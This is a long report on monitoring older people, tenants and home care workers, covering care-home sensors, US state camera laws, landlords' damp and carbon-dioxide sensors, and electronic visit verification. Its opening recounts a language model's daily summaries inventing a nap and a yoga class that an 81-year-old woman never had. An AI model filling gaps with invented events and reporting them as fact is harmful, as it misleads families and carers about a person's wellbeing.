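A system's record of someone's day can be wrong. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe how they installed 33 sensors in the flat of an 81-year-old American woman and gave her a smartwatch. For three months, a language model turned the data into a daily summary for her son. One summary reported a nap when she had been at the doctor's, and mentioned a yoga class she had not attended. The software had apparently filled in her day from her usual routine.

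She feared that even accurate sentences in the summaries would mislead her son. The kitchen had many sensors and there were none outdoors, so the early summaries made it look as if she did "absolutely nothing", although she walked her dog three times a day. She and her son got on well, and he took her message about the nap as a correction. The study covered only this family, and a son who wanted to prove that his mother was failing could have used the same summaries as evidence.

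### Restricting her after a warning

Whoever receives an alert may feel responsible for what happens next. If a care home's software rates a woman as likely to fall because she gets up more often at night, staff could check her medicines and leave a light on. Or they could tell her to stay in bed, which takes less effort and protects them from blame.

There is a hint of this effect in the ATTILA trial, where more people in the group with the full package of devices moved into care because of safety concerns. But the numbers were small, and some of those moves may have been right.

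Inspectors from CQC, which regulates care in England, found that staff at a care home in Essex had alarms on people's bedroom doors that told them when a door opened. Staff had also locked every toilet, so nobody could use one without a member of staff. The home had no record that anyone had consented to the locked toilets or that they were in anyone's best interests. The inspectors saw signs of a "closed culture". The alarms would have made that culture easier to enforce, though they probably didn't create it.

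Care notes usually record a decision to confine someone but not what prompted it, so cases in which a risk score led directly to confinement would be hard to find even if they were common. A care home could make them easier to find by recording each new restriction, the alert or score that prompted it, and the less restrictive options that staff tried.

### Replacing visits and night checks

Some care homes openly use sensors to reduce checks by staff. Care England's *Modernising Night-Time Care* promotes a report that the industry body produced with Adaptive Care, which supplies acoustic monitors that detect unusual sounds in residents' rooms. Staff in six homes had made nearly 94,000 night checks in three months, taking more than 8,000 hours. After the homes introduced the system, routine room entries fell by 90 per cent.

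Those figures imply about five minutes a check, or nearly 15 staff hours a night in each home. If the time fell in proportion to the number of checks, each home freed about 13 hours a night, which is more than one person's shift. Care England expects staff to spend the freed time on more meaningful care. A provider short of money could instead employ one fewer person at night, which might leave nobody free when two residents need help at once.

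The report also claims a 74.5 per cent reduction in falls, made up of 64.5 per cent "true falls" and 9 per cent suspected falls that led to an emergency call, although those two figures add up to 73.5. The evidence comes from providers that use the technology, and the randomised trials of alarms in hospitals found no reduction close to this size.

Fewer checks can still be an improvement, because hourly visits wake people up. The Journal reports that Irish inspectors criticised a Dublin home for making hourly checks every night without a documented reason. Sanctuary Care's *Acoustic monitoring* describes a trial limited to residents who had consented, which seems a reasonable way to find out who would rather not be woken.

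Care providers misuse sensors when they use them to replace in-person checks that someone needs. A motion sensor can show that a woman living alone is out of bed, but it can't detect her swollen ankle or talk to her, and the care worker may be the only person she speaks to that day. Providers should therefore record how many minutes of staff time each person gets before and after the sensors are installed.

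Equipment also does little good in a badly run home. OnTheWight reported that inspectors found a home on the Isle of Wight wasn't properly using its fall and movement detectors, and that call bells were out of people's reach. *CQC puts Essex care home with CCTV in residents rooms* (Green, 2024) describes Ashingdon Hall, which had cameras in the bedrooms of its dementia suite. Inspectors found no evidence that the provider had considered anything less intrusive, and the provider couldn't show whether everyone there was getting enough to drink.

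### When families use devices to expose abuse

Relatives also install devices because they distrust the staff. In 2017 Mary Ann Papp, a 75-year-old in a Minnesota nursing home, developed a serious foot infection. Her daughter thought the staff were neglecting her mother and put a camera in the room. Staff reportedly unplugged the camera and turned it away from the bed during care, until the daughter's husband bolted it to the furniture (Levy, Kilgour and Berridge, 2019, *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space*). The state health department eventually upheld the family's right to use it.

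Hidden cameras have exposed serious cruelty. The Florida House of Representatives' *Electronic Monitoring Devices in Long-term Care Facilities* (2025), an analysis by committee staff, lists several cases, including one in which a camera in an Oklahoma City nursing home filmed employees taunting a 96-year-old woman and stuffing latex gloves into her mouth. Her family won $1.2 million in 2015. *Hidden camera catches alleged abuse at state-run veterans home* (Rosenblum and Danuff, 2026) describes footage that appears to show an assault on a Gulf War veteran in New York State.

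England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), accepts such recordings. It passes them to the inspector responsible for the service and may share them with the police or the council, according to its *How we will use your recordings*.

These cases show that a camera can catch an abuser, but not how often cameras prevent abuse, because nobody reports on cameras that record only ordinary care. Levy and colleagues found virtually no research on whether monitoring in residents' rooms detects or deters abuse.

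Motion sensors and radar would be better at exposing neglect than violence. A record could show that nobody entered a resident's room between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though the care plan called for two visits. But if it showed a second person by the bed at 3 a.m., it could not show whether a nurse was turning the resident over or hitting her.

### What US state laws allow

The United States has no federal law on cameras in nursing-home residents' rooms, according to Levy and colleagues, who counted seven states with their own rules. A factsheet from the National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA, 2020) listed nine. By February 2025 the Florida analysts counted 19, of which 17 also covered assisted living, where residents usually need less nursing. States approach the subject differently. In acts from 2026, Illinois extended an existing law, Connecticut added a right for people in residential care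 homes to its nursing-home rules, and Arizona required only disclosure.

Illinois has the most detailed rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning regulation* extends them from nursing homes to assisted living on 1 January 2027. The change affects about 28,600 residents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Illinois Expands Electronic Monitoring Rights to Assisted Living and Shared Housing*.

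A resident may install a device at her own expense after giving written consent. If a doctor finds that she cannot understand the consequences, and she has not objected, someone else may consent for her. The act ranks the people who can do so, starting with anyone she has named as her health care agent. An adult child can consent only with the written agreement of the resident's other adult children.

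That person must first ask the resident, in front of an employee, whether she wants the monitoring, and must explain that she can refuse. She can object in words or through visible behavior. A court-appointed guardian with full powers is exempt from this step, which is unfortunate because residents with such guardians are among those least able to complain.

Anyone sharing the room must also consent in writing. Either resident can set conditions, such as no sound recording, or turning the device off while someone is dressing or an intimate partner is visiting. If a roommate refuses, the home must offer to move one of them to another shared room if there is space, and if there isn't, check again every two weeks. The home must switch the device off if a new roommate refuses consent, but only "may" switch it off if an existing roommate withdraws consent.

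A sign at the door must tell visitors about the monitoring, and the facility cannot view recordings without written permission. *Right to Electronic Monitoring Extended to Illinois Assisted and Shared Living Facilities*, from the law firm Hinshaw, explains that retaliating against a resident for using a device can bring a fine of up to $10,000. These rules protect residents much better from the facility than from their families. A daughter who consented on her mother's behalf faces limits on sharing the recordings, but the amended sections do not limit how often she watches them.

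The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Technology for Virtual Monitoring* (2026) has no equivalent procedure for asking a resident who lacks capacity. The Arizona Legislature's *electronic monitoring; long-term care* (2026) gives residents no right to install monitoring devices. Facilities have to tell the state whether they allow the devices, and the state publishes the answers.

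| | Illinois | Connecticut | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Nursing homes; assisted living from 1 January 2027 | Residential care homes, from 1 October 2026 | Nursing homes and assisted living, with disclosure due by 1 December 2026 |
| Who may install a device | The resident, or someone consenting for her | The resident, with a representative able to handle the notices | Whoever the facility allows |
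| Roommates | Written consent, with conditions | Written consent; monitoring stops if anyone withdraws it | No rule |
| Notice | Sign at the room | Notice on the door, and seven days' written notice to the home | Disclosures on a public website |
| Devices covered | A fixed video camera, an audio recorder or both | A device capable of remote audio or video communication | A fixed device that captures, records or broadcasts audio or video |

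### The gap in the definitions

All three definitions depend on sound or pictures. Radar without a microphone, Wi-Fi sensing, bed mats and motion detectors provide neither, so the roommate-consent rules in Illinois and Connecticut don't apply to them, although other privacy laws may.

Suppose two women share a room in Illinois, and one woman's son wants to know when she gets up at night. Her roommate can refuse a camera, or have it turned off while her own partner visits, but the act gives her no say over a radar, even though it may pick up her movements and her partner's. Shared rooms are common, and in Florida they hold 84 per cent of nursing-home beds.

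The gap also disadvantages residents who want to be monitored. Illinois gives them a right to a camera but not to a radar, so a home could apparently refuse a radar but have to accept a camera, which reveals more.

Small differences in hardware could decide which rules apply. Researchers who tested the Chirp radar for measuring walking speed left its microphone off. Connecticut's act covers devices "capable of" remote audio communication, so it might cover the Chirp even with the microphone off, but not an otherwise identical radar without one.

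Arizona comes closest to closing the gap. Its facilities must separately disclose any technology that lets them "monitor and identify" who enters a resident's room and follow that person's movement or activity there. The rule could cover worn tags used with room sensors, but it might not cover radar that follows people without identifying them. It does not cover a device that a relative installs. Disclosure on a state website also does not mean that a roommate has consented.

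Legislators could define a monitoring device by what it can reveal, such as whether someone is in a room, where they are and whether they have company. The *CCTV guidance questionnaire*, which an inspectorate sent to care providers while preparing new guidance, already counts door, movement, bed and falls sensors as monitoring technology. But Bedspace's *The Use of Surveillance Technology*, a handbook for care staff, still suggests door sensors as a way to gather information without "recording people". Door sensors are usually less intrusive than cameras, but one in a private room records when visitors arrive and leave.

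### Safeguards in the product

Legal rules may not help much against a son who misuses a tracking app, partly because data protection law often exempts purely household use. *Still unsafe*, a 2026 article on online safety for women, argues that early smart-home designers assumed a "harmonious household" and overlooked users who would use the technology against the people they lived with. Several design choices could make such misuse harder.

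Each viewer should have a separate account, because a log of who looked at what is of little use if the whole family shares one password. The monitored person should be able to read the log in plain language, for example "Mark looked at your bedroom record 14 times this week", and on paper if she doesn't use a screen. If she can't follow it, an independent advocate or whoever reviews her care could read it for her.

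A log can reveal misuse only after it has happened. In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a care worker proposed a sign that would show when the family was watching through a camera. A light on a radar sensor could do the same for the resident, provided it came on whenever someone opened the live map of her rooms.

Relatives mostly don't need that map. If an alert tells a son that his mother may have fallen in the bathroom, he can phone her or send a neighbour. If responders need more detail, the system could open the live view for 15 minutes after an alert and log each time it does. Someone could still set off false alerts to see the live view, but a suspicious number of them would show up in the log.

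The monitored person could also check information before the system sends it. Li and colleagues gave the mother in their study about an hour each morning to delete sentences from the summary or stop it entirely, and if she did nothing, the system sent it. She deleted ten sentences, all on three of the 90 days with a summary. Her son could not see what she had removed, and when this occurred to him, he said he wouldn't mind. But the web page showed him her step count for the day so far before she had reviewed anything.

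Sending information by default suited a healthy woman who checked her email every morning. Someone who is forgetful, or afraid of her son, would be safer if the system sent only a message that she was up and held back the rest until she approved it. She should also be able to remove his access without the app telling him at once, because an abuser who learns he has lost access may come to her home.

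## What can landlords learn from sensors in their tenants' homes?

Councils and housing associations in England fit sensors mainly to find damp, mould and cold. A typical set measures humidity, temperature and carbon dioxide. Tenants' breathing, cooking and washing affect these readings, so these social landlords can also learn about the tenants from them.

Awaab's Law has made landlords keener to have this information. The law is named after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in December 2020 after prolonged exposure to mould in his social home. Since 27 October 2025, social landlords in England have had 24 hours to deal with an emergency hazard. For significant damp and mould, they have 10 working days to investigate and another five to make the home safe. On 30 November 2026 the government extended these limits to other hazards, including excess cold and heat, according to the housing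 ministry's *Social tenants get stronger protections from unsafe homes* (MHCLG, 2026). The government is also consulting on protecting private renters.

Many landlords still miss the deadlines for investigating damp and mould. According to Housing Management & Maintenance's *Housemark reveals confidence gap as landlords prepare for Awaab's Law duties*, 70 per cent of landlords investigated more than nine in ten significant damp and mould hazards on time in May 2026. The other 30 per cent missed the deadline for at least one in ten.

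The deadlines apply whether or not a home has sensors, but sensors can reveal damp before anyone complains and still send readings when nobody answers the door. In HQN's *Preparing for Awaab's Law* (2025), a study for council and housing bodies, landlords gave stigma, hoarding, fear of eviction and misunderstanding as the main reasons they couldn't get into homes. One landlord found that tenants were often at home but hadn't heard the bell, which a louder bell would fix. Sensors may not reassure tenants who fear eviction, because the devices report from inside their homes.

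The only counts of homes with these sensors seem to come from suppliers. HQN found "a number of organisations" investing in sensors or trying them out. *If Homes Could Talk* (Gardiner and Demougin, 2025), a report for the housing-sector group Disruptive Innovators Network, found that only a small minority of pilots had led to widespread use.

### Counting people by their breath

People breathe out carbon dioxide and ventilation removes it. If the air in a room is well mixed, then

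V × dC/dt = G − Q × C

where V is the room's volume, C is the concentration above the outdoor level, G is the amount people emit each second and Q is the flow of outdoor air into the room. When the concentration stops changing, the left side is zero, so C = G/Q.

The law firm Birketts warns landlords that carbon dioxide levels can indicate how many people are in a property and where they prefer to gather. One resting person breathes out about 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second. In a room ventilated at 10 litres a second, that raises the concentration by 0.005/10 = 0.0005, or 500 parts per million (ppm). Two people raise it by 1,000 ppm.

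The weak point is the ventilation rate, which a landlord rarely knows.

| People at rest | 5 litres a second | 10 litres a second | 20 litres a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 ppm | 500 ppm | 250 ppm |
| Two | 2,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 500 ppm |
| Four | 4,000 ppm | 2,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm |

A carbon dioxide reading of 1,000 ppm above the outdoor level could come from two people, one person with the window shut, or four with it open.

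After everyone leaves a room, the excess carbon dioxide falls at a rate that depends on the fresh air supply divided by the room's volume. In a 30-cubic-metre bedroom with 10 litres a second of fresh air, it halves in about 35 minutes. A landlord with the floor plan could use the sensor's readings of this fall to work out the ventilation rate, then estimate how many people had been there.

The first readings after people enter a room can also indicate how many there are. When one person enters that bedroom after it has long been empty, the carbon dioxide level rises by nearly 50 ppm in the first five minutes. With two people it rises by nearly 100 ppm, and ventilation has little effect that early. Foster reported in an older article for the trade magazine Inside Housing that the housing association Orbit had sensors that sent readings every five minutes.

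Several things can spoil the estimate:

- The level takes time to settle. In the same bedroom it reaches only 63 per cent of its final value after 50 minutes.
- Open doors mix the air between rooms, and an open window changes the ventilation rate halfway through the evening.
- A sleeping child emits less than a resting adult, and someone exercising emits much more.
- A gas hob can swamp everything else. A 2-kilowatt burner emits about 0.054 litres a second, as much as 11 people at rest.
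- Sensors drift if nobody recalibrates them.

One evening's reading is therefore poor evidence that somebody has moved in. Bedroom readings at twice their usual level every night for two months are better evidence, although the tenant may just have started closing the window in October.

A sharp rise in bathroom humidity at 6:30 each morning probably means a shower, and a living room that stays at 14 degrees in January may mean that the tenant can't afford the heating. Perth and Kinross Council, in Scotland, suspected fuel poverty from the readings in one tenant's home. Staff contacted the tenant, gave advice on heating and ventilation, and explained where to get help with energy costs. The council says the tenant then had fewer headaches and slept better.

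### What tenants said about the sensors

The fullest evidence on tenants' views comes from *Smart Homes, Healthy Homes* (Wallace, Horne and colleagues, 2022), an evaluation of HomeLINK sensors in a northern English city. The researchers sent a survey to 1,100 council tenants and got 156 usable replies. They also interviewed 17 tenants, held a focus group with five housing staff and analysed data from 49 homes with sensors in the living room, kitchen and bathroom. HomeLINK was a partner in the research. The funding ended halfway through, so the researchers did not make the planned before-and-after comparison of tenants.

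Of those who replied, 74 per cent were comfortable with the idea of sensors and 9 per cent were uncomfortable. They were much less relaxed about who else might see the data:

| Who could see the data | Comfortable with sharing |
|---|---|
| Landlord | 73% |
| Health professionals | 56% |
| Family | 51% |
| Social workers | 19% |
| Social care staff | 19% |

The 74 per cent figure needs careful interpretation, partly because only 14 per cent of the tenants approached sent a usable reply. The question also described sensors that monitored air quality, heating and temperature, or checked that fire alarms worked, and did not mention counting people. Most interviewees thought of the sensors as recording the property, not the household. Tenants who agree to let a landlord detect damp have not agreed to let the landlord work out whether a partner stays over. Wallace and colleagues also note that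 many interviewees had never considered the issues before, so their opinions might easily change.

In Smartline, a six-year University of Exeter project, researchers worked with more than 300 residents of Coastline Housing in Cornwall, putting sensors in their homes and giving them regular questionnaires. *The potential role of sensor technology and data intelligence in eliminating mould*, from the university, reports that a mouldy smell was linked to a higher risk of asthma, though people can notice that smell without sensors. The project also used sensor data to model the risk of mould. Its team concluded that landlords need enough staff to respond in person, and called for industry-wide standards to ensure that tenants can see the data and that it serves their interests.

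Gardiner and Demougin cite a Smartline interview study in which tenants' early enthusiasm for monitoring declined when they felt excluded from decisions. Their own research, between February and June 2025, combined 39 interviews with landlords, suppliers and other companies, a review of more than 50 sources, and workshops and surveys with tenants. They found that landlords often involved tenants too late and that a lack of trust was one of ten barriers to wider use. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud services for connected devices, was on the committee that funded and guided the project. That may help explain why the report treats wider use as the goal, although its account of failed pilots reflects poorly on the industry.

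### Do the sensors find damp?

The HomeLINK software rated 35 of the 49 homes at medium or high risk of damp and mould, including 16 of the 20 whose tenants had reported it. In the wider survey, about half of tenants reported damp or mould. The software may have found problems that tenants had missed or given up reporting, or it may have overestimated the risk. The evaluation doesn't show which, because it compared the ratings only with tenants' reports.

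The software was bad at detecting draughts. Twelve tenants with sensors had complained of draughts or poor insulation, but the software detected a risk of draughts in only one of their homes. A landlord who trusted the dashboard over the tenants could have dismissed the other 11 tenants' complaints.

### Misuse that has happened and misuse that tenants fear

Landlords have used monitoring to look for illegal subletting. Foster describes a security system that Newham Council in London introduced at several blocks after problems with subletting and antisocial behaviour. She also reports that benefit fraud investigators could ask landlords for data on who was living in a home, including CCTV footage and key-fob records. These examples involve cameras and doors, and there does not seem to be a documented English case of a landlord using carbon dioxide readings to detect subletting. However, estimating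 the number of occupants from those readings is simple enough that a landlord might try it.

Sensors would be a bad way for landlords to catch tenants who cheat. A landlord can infer from the readings that two people probably sleep in a flat, but not whether the second is a lodger, a partner or a sister visiting from abroad. If the flat appears empty for two months, the tenant may be illegally leaving it unused, or she may be in hospital.

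A landlord may have a good reason to want to know about overcrowding. In the HomeLINK survey, homes with damp had an average of 2.33 people, compared with 1.77 in homes without it. A landlord who learned that five people were living in a two-bedroom flat could offer them a bigger home, but so few are available that it may be easier to start asking whether the tenants had broken their tenancy agreement.

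Landlords have blamed tenants for mould, a practice criticised in 2021 by the Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints about social landlords in England. When Wallace and colleagues met housing staff that year, the discussion was mainly about tenants' lifestyles, and staff thought the chief benefit of the sensors would be to educate tenants. Yet the survey found no statistically significant link between damp and drying clothes indoors, boiling pans without lids or failing to open windows. Household size, income source and some kinds of disrepair were more closely related to damp. The sample was too small to rule out any effect of behaviour, but the results give landlords little reason to start by lecturing tenants about their habits.

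In 2025, HQN found "no hint" of the old attitude that tenants are to blame for damp, though much of its evidence came from landlords describing their own work. Sensors could revive that attitude because staff could cite a graph of high humidity as evidence against a tenant, even though the graph looks much the same whether the moisture comes from a shower or a leaking roof.

Environmental sensors have raised fears that landlords will use the readings to pressure tenants to leave, but there appears to be no recorded case of an English landlord evicting someone because of them. The fear still matters because a tenant who expects her landlord to use the data against her may unplug the sensor or stop reporting repairs.

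### When the data help the tenant

The same data can also be used as evidence against the landlord. If humidity in a child's bedroom stays above 80 per cent from November to February and the landlord receives an alert every week, he will find it hard to claim that he didn't know. Birketts advises that the Housing Ombudsman would treat sensor data as relevant evidence and would want to know why a landlord had ignored a warning.

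Both tenants and staff saw that the readings could be used as evidence against the landlord. One tenant told Wallace and colleagues that she felt "fobbed off" when she reported problems, and that the readings would be proof. Staff feared that tenants would use the data to sue. A cautious landlord might therefore choose not to collect readings that he could later have to explain, which would protect him more than his tenants' health.

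Even carbon dioxide data can work in a tenant's favour. Suppose a family goes away for two weeks and the carbon dioxide falls to the outdoor level, but the bedroom stays as damp as before. Nobody was there to shower, cook or breathe, so the moisture probably came from the building. A weekend away would be weaker evidence, because walls and furniture release stored moisture for a while.

None of this helps a tenant who can't access the record. HomeLINK gave tenants an app, but 17 per cent of those surveyed had no broadband at home, and a live display is little help in a dispute about conditions last winter. Tenants need a copy they can download and keep, including after they move out. They also need to know that the law protects them. MHCLG's *Awaab's Law* (2026), based on interviews with 30 tenants and focus groups with 35 landlords, found that few tenants knew much about the law, and several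 with unresolved problems wished they had heard of it sooner.

### Can a tenant say no?

Many landlords ask tenants before installing sensors. Orbit told Foster that it installed them only where customers agreed, sometimes offering an incentive, and could remove them if they caused problems. The HomeLINK researchers also got permission.

It is less clear whether an English landlord could insist on installing sensors. Landlords can generally enter a home to inspect its condition after giving proper notice, but a right to make a brief visit doesn't obviously include a right to install a device that records for years. The answer may depend on the tenancy agreement, and it depends partly on general data protection law, which does not always require consent.

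Sensors are harder to refuse when they are combined with safety devices. Gardiner and Demougin list one range of devices that covers fire safety as well as temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. A tenant may have a very good reason to refuse a carbon dioxide sensor but no good reason to refuse a smoke alarm, so the landlord should let her accept the alarm without the sensor. The landlord should also carry out repairs just as quickly if she refuses the sensor.

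A landlord worried only about mould may not need carbon dioxide readings. Gardiner and Demougin cite a model of mould growth that uses humidity and temperature, and they describe one product that measures only those two. They add that this product works without capturing personal data, but that claim goes too far if it reports often enough to show when someone showers. Daily averages would usually be enough, because mould takes days to grow. Carbon dioxide readings are useful for finding out whether poor ventilation is to blame, but a surveyor could take them for a fortnight, with the tenant's agreement, and then remove the sensor.

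### New York's law on tenants' data

Most American disputes have been about the systems that let tenants into their homes. In 2019, tenants in the Hell's Kitchen area of Manhattan who objected to app-controlled locks won a settlement that entitled them to ordinary keys. The same year, the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a large rent-stabilised complex in Brooklyn, dropped a plan for facial-recognition entry after more than 130 tenants raised objections with the state housing regulator.

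New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act, passed in 2021, covers apartment buildings with electronic entry systems, such as key fobs, phone apps and face scanners. Owners must get a tenant's express consent before collecting her data for the system, and must normally delete entry records within 90 days. They may not track how often tenants and their guests come and go as a way to harass or evict tenants. The act also limits what data owners can collect about tenants' use of utilities and the internet.

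England has no equivalent law written for tenants, and the act's ban on using entry records for eviction would be worth copying. But the act's coverage depends on the type of device, which leaves much the same gap as in the Illinois rules on cameras in care homes. A carbon dioxide sensor doesn't open a door or measure a utility, so the act probably doesn't cover it, even though the sensor could show that a guest had stayed all night when the entry system recorded only her arrival.

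The Hell's Kitchen settlement may be the more useful model for damp sensors because it gave tenants another way to get through the door. Similarly, an English tenant who refuses a sensor could have a right to regular visits from a surveyor with a damp meter.

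## What can employers learn about people who work in a home?

A client's home is also a care worker's workplace, so sensors that a family installs to monitor the client also record the worker. In a made-up example, an agency has promised a woman who lives alone a 45-minute visit each morning. Her front door opens at 8:02. For the next half hour the kitchen and bathroom sensors often fire at the same moment, which suggests that two people are there, and at 8:33 the door opens again. Anyone with the rota can work out which worker came, and may conclude that she left 14 minutes early. In fact she went to fetch the woman's tablets from the chemist, which the sensors in the home can't detect.

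Researchers seem to have barely studied employers who use room sensors in this way. They know much more about the phone systems that check home visits in the United States and Britain, and about families who film care workers.

### What care workers fear and hope for

In late 2024, researchers held workshops for *We Are the Dirty Hands*, a study led from Stanford University. The participants were 18 personal health aides, who help people in their own homes, and six certified nursing assistants, who work in care facilities. The title comes from an aide who pointed out that doctors and nurses don't put clients on the toilet.

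The system they discussed was hypothetical. The researchers presented it through a written scenario, mock-up screens and a short animated film, in which sensors predict that a Mr Jones may fall and his carer gets an alert while she is doing the laundry. Each workshop took two sessions of about three hours:

1. Participants practised on an imaginary "intelligent toilet" that monitors health, and suggested ways to redesign it.
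2. They listed the people the care system might affect and how it could help or harm them.
3. They proposed changes that would reduce the harms and keep the benefits.
4. They acted out situations in which a benefit and a harm occurred together, then designed something to deal with them.

Many of the aides feared for their income. One said the system would reduce their workload but could also "cut down our hours", which can mean lower pay for hourly workers. Another asked, without prompting, whether it would take away her job, and then suggested kicking the robot. The nursing assistants were less worried because their patients need so much hands-on help.

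Aides also worried that families or agencies would misread what they saw on camera. One aide designed a button for logging what she was doing, so that she would have her own evidence. Several aides said they were not allowed to use the bathroom in clients' homes but sometimes did, and they feared that the imaginary toilet would reveal this, even though it had no camera. A cheap motion sensor in the bathroom could reveal the same thing if it detected movement while the bed mat showed that the client was still lying down.

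Some aides hoped that cameras would protect them. One described clients who pinch and hit, and another said that families don't believe aides who report rudeness. A third wanted a record of her hours to support a request for a raise. Motion sensors could help document hours, but they can't show whether a client pinched or hit an aide.

The aides were not always protective of their clients' privacy. Their suggestions for tracking clients included a body camera, a leash and an ankle monitor, and one aide liked that the system would catch a client with diabetes secretly eating chocolate.

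The researchers turned the discussions into five guidelines:

- Fit the system to each worker's role, training and authority.
- Give workers some control over monitoring, and a way to report incidents and explain what the record shows.
- Design for the tensions between clients, families and workers.
- Use sensors only where they support care.
- Support workers' training without replacing hands-on experience.

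Control over monitoring may be the hardest of these to provide, because a worker who switches off the sensors also switches off her client's fall detector. As a compromise, the system could keep the alarm running during visits but store no location record, since somebody is there to help. The family would then have no location evidence if the worker did nothing during a visit.

The workshops included only 18 aides, all Pacific Islanders. These experienced workers described what they expect from such a system, which may differ from what would happen if they had to work with one.

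### Checking visits by phone

Electronic visit verification, which electronically records when and where a home care visit takes place, has a longer track record. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, makes states require it for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The deadlines were 1 January 2020 for personal care and 1 January 2023 for home health services, according to Medicaid's page *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*. States that don't comply can lose up to 1 per cent of their federal matching funds.

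The system has to record the type of service, the client, the worker, the date, the location, and the visit's start and end times. According to federal slides published by ADvancing States, the law does not require continuous tracking as people move around the community. However, an online timesheet confirmed by both worker and client is not enough.

States can choose the technology used for electronic visit verification. For *Views of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) among home-based personal assistance services consumers*, Gallopyn and Iezzoni (2020) heard about several methods, each with drawbacks.

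| Method | How it indicates location | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Call from the client's landline | The phone number | The worker has to start and finish at the client's home |
| Code from a small box in the home | Only someone at the box can read the code | The same |
| Tablet kept in the home | The tablet stays there | The same |
| App on the worker's own phone | GPS | It tracks her personal phone and may get the location wrong |

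One worker told Gallopyn and Iezzoni that the app might place her in Cambridge when she was with a client in East Boston. Mateescu (2024) reports in *Working against the Clock* that some systems also check the worker's identity biometrically.

Ohio issued smartphones with cameras and microphones. The state said that it had disabled the cameras and that the microphone came on only when someone used the recording function. Data & Society's *When Verification is Also Surveillance* reports that some clients didn't believe this and kept the devices in a drawer, the garage or the doghouse.

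### How tracking the worker restricts the client

A record of where a worker starts and ends her visits also shows where her client was, or was supposed to be. Mateescu interviewed 20 workers and clients across the United States, as well as advocates and activists, for *Electronic Visit Verification*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. She found that the monitoring had a chilling effect on the daily lives of disabled and older people.

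Some apps use a geofence, a virtual boundary around an approved address, and send a message when a worker clocks in outside it. A client who wants to meet her worker at the shops may worry that the message will delay the worker's pay, and so stay at home even if nobody has forbidden her to go out.

That worry was reasonable in Arkansas. After the state introduced its app, a letter described the geofence messages as purely informational and the payment problems as mostly solved. But in late July, a guest on Marketplace's *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects* was still hearing about workers owed pay dating back to March.

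Gallopyn and Iezzoni collected examples of what clients could lose. One client said the system was "making us prisoners in our own homes". Another sometimes met a worker in town for 20 minutes to empty a leg bag and get something to eat, and couldn't see how they would check in and out for that. A third suggested that her worker go to the grocery shop before coming to the house, but the worker said she had to clock in first.

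These views may not be typical. The researchers had not planned to ask about visit verification, so they heard only from the 13 clients and 10 workers who brought it up, and people with complaints were probably more likely to do so. Most of the clients managed their own care, and only one was 65 or over. An older woman who rarely leaves her flat would lose less. Still, *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021) reports similar complaints from 12 clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas, most of whom thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

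Room sensors would not solve this problem, because if an agency used them to confirm visits, the worker and client would have to be at home, as they do with a landline.

### Does it prevent fraud and missed visits?

Employers and public payers have a serious reason to check on home visits, because they can't see what happens in a client's home and a paper timesheet shows only what somebody wrote on it. A missed visit wastes public money and may leave a person in bed without food or medicine. Miller and colleagues trace the American mandate to reports by the health department's inspector general that raised concerns about fraud, waste and abuse in Medicaid personal care.

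Disability groups accept that some fraud occurs but told lawmakers there was no evidence that it was widespread. Five of the 13 clients in Gallopyn and Iezzoni's study found verification useful in some situations. One, whose worker didn't want to do all her assigned tasks, thought it right that the worker would not get paid for hours she didn't work. Another client said people should be able to choose whether to have it.

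Showing whether the system reduced fraud or missed visits would require comparing improper payments and missed visits in places with and without it, which interviews cannot do. *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument* (Wachira and Kiriama, 2026) looks for anomalies in Massachusetts visit records. Such an analysis can help an investigator decide where to look, but a bad phone signal, a forgotten clock-out or a trip to the pharmacy can also produce an odd record. Even a perfect record proves only that someone clocked in and out at the right times and place, not that the worker washed the client or gave her breakfast.

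Some care companies also want lighter rules. *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (2026), a set of slides from the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association, lists reducing the administrative burden among the industry's priorities.

### Unpaid minutes in Britain

In England, councils buy most of their home care from private companies, and some require those companies to monitor visits electronically. Workers log in and out through the client's phone, scan a tag on the client's file, or carry a phone with GPS. In *Taking worker productivity to a new level*, Moore and Hayes (2017) studied two neighbouring councils in south-west England in 2014 and 2015. They interviewed council officers, care providers and the technology supplier, and examined the contracts.

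The official reasons for monitoring were compliance, efficiency and quality. Moore and Hayes argue that saving money could also be a motive. Once a system records exactly when a worker enters and leaves each home, a council can pay the company only for the minutes spent there, and the company can pay the worker the same way. One of the councils had begun to buy care by the minute.

Suppose a worker earns £14 for each hour in clients' homes. She is out from 7 a.m. to 1 p.m., spending four and a half hours with clients and an hour and a half travelling and waiting. She earns £63, or £10.50 for each hour she is out. Moore and Hayes warn that a worker's pay can fall below the legal minimum when it is averaged over all the time she is available. They cite a 2012 industry estimate that travel took up 19 per cent of workers' available hours and was generally unpaid.

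A care worker may not be paid for staying longer either. One worker explained that staff often stayed on when a client had fallen or was unwell, but received no pay for time beyond the contracted visit. If a company deducts pay for short visits and ignores long ones, its precise records benefit only the company. The same records could help a worker prove how much unpaid care she had given, if she could get a copy.

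Care companies can use the technology without leaving workers' time unpaid. Some councils adopted a charter from the trade union UNISON and paid care companies enough to cover a living wage and travel time. Zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, make the problem worse because a worker who complains about unpaid time may get fewer visits the next week. In 2016, 58 per cent of home care workers in England had such contracts.

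### Filmed by the family

A care worker may have to satisfy her client's relatives as well as her employer. For *Sex, Class and CCTV*, Hayes (2015) interviewed 30 women working in British home care between 2012 and 2014. All knew that families might install cameras, and most knew or suspected that they were likely to be filmed at work. One employer had warned its staff in writing that there could be a camera in any house at any time.

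None of the women had complained to their employers. Several said they had "nothing to hide", and one thought people should be wary of colleagues who complained. That attitude makes it hard for anyone to object, because objecting suggests that they have something to hide.

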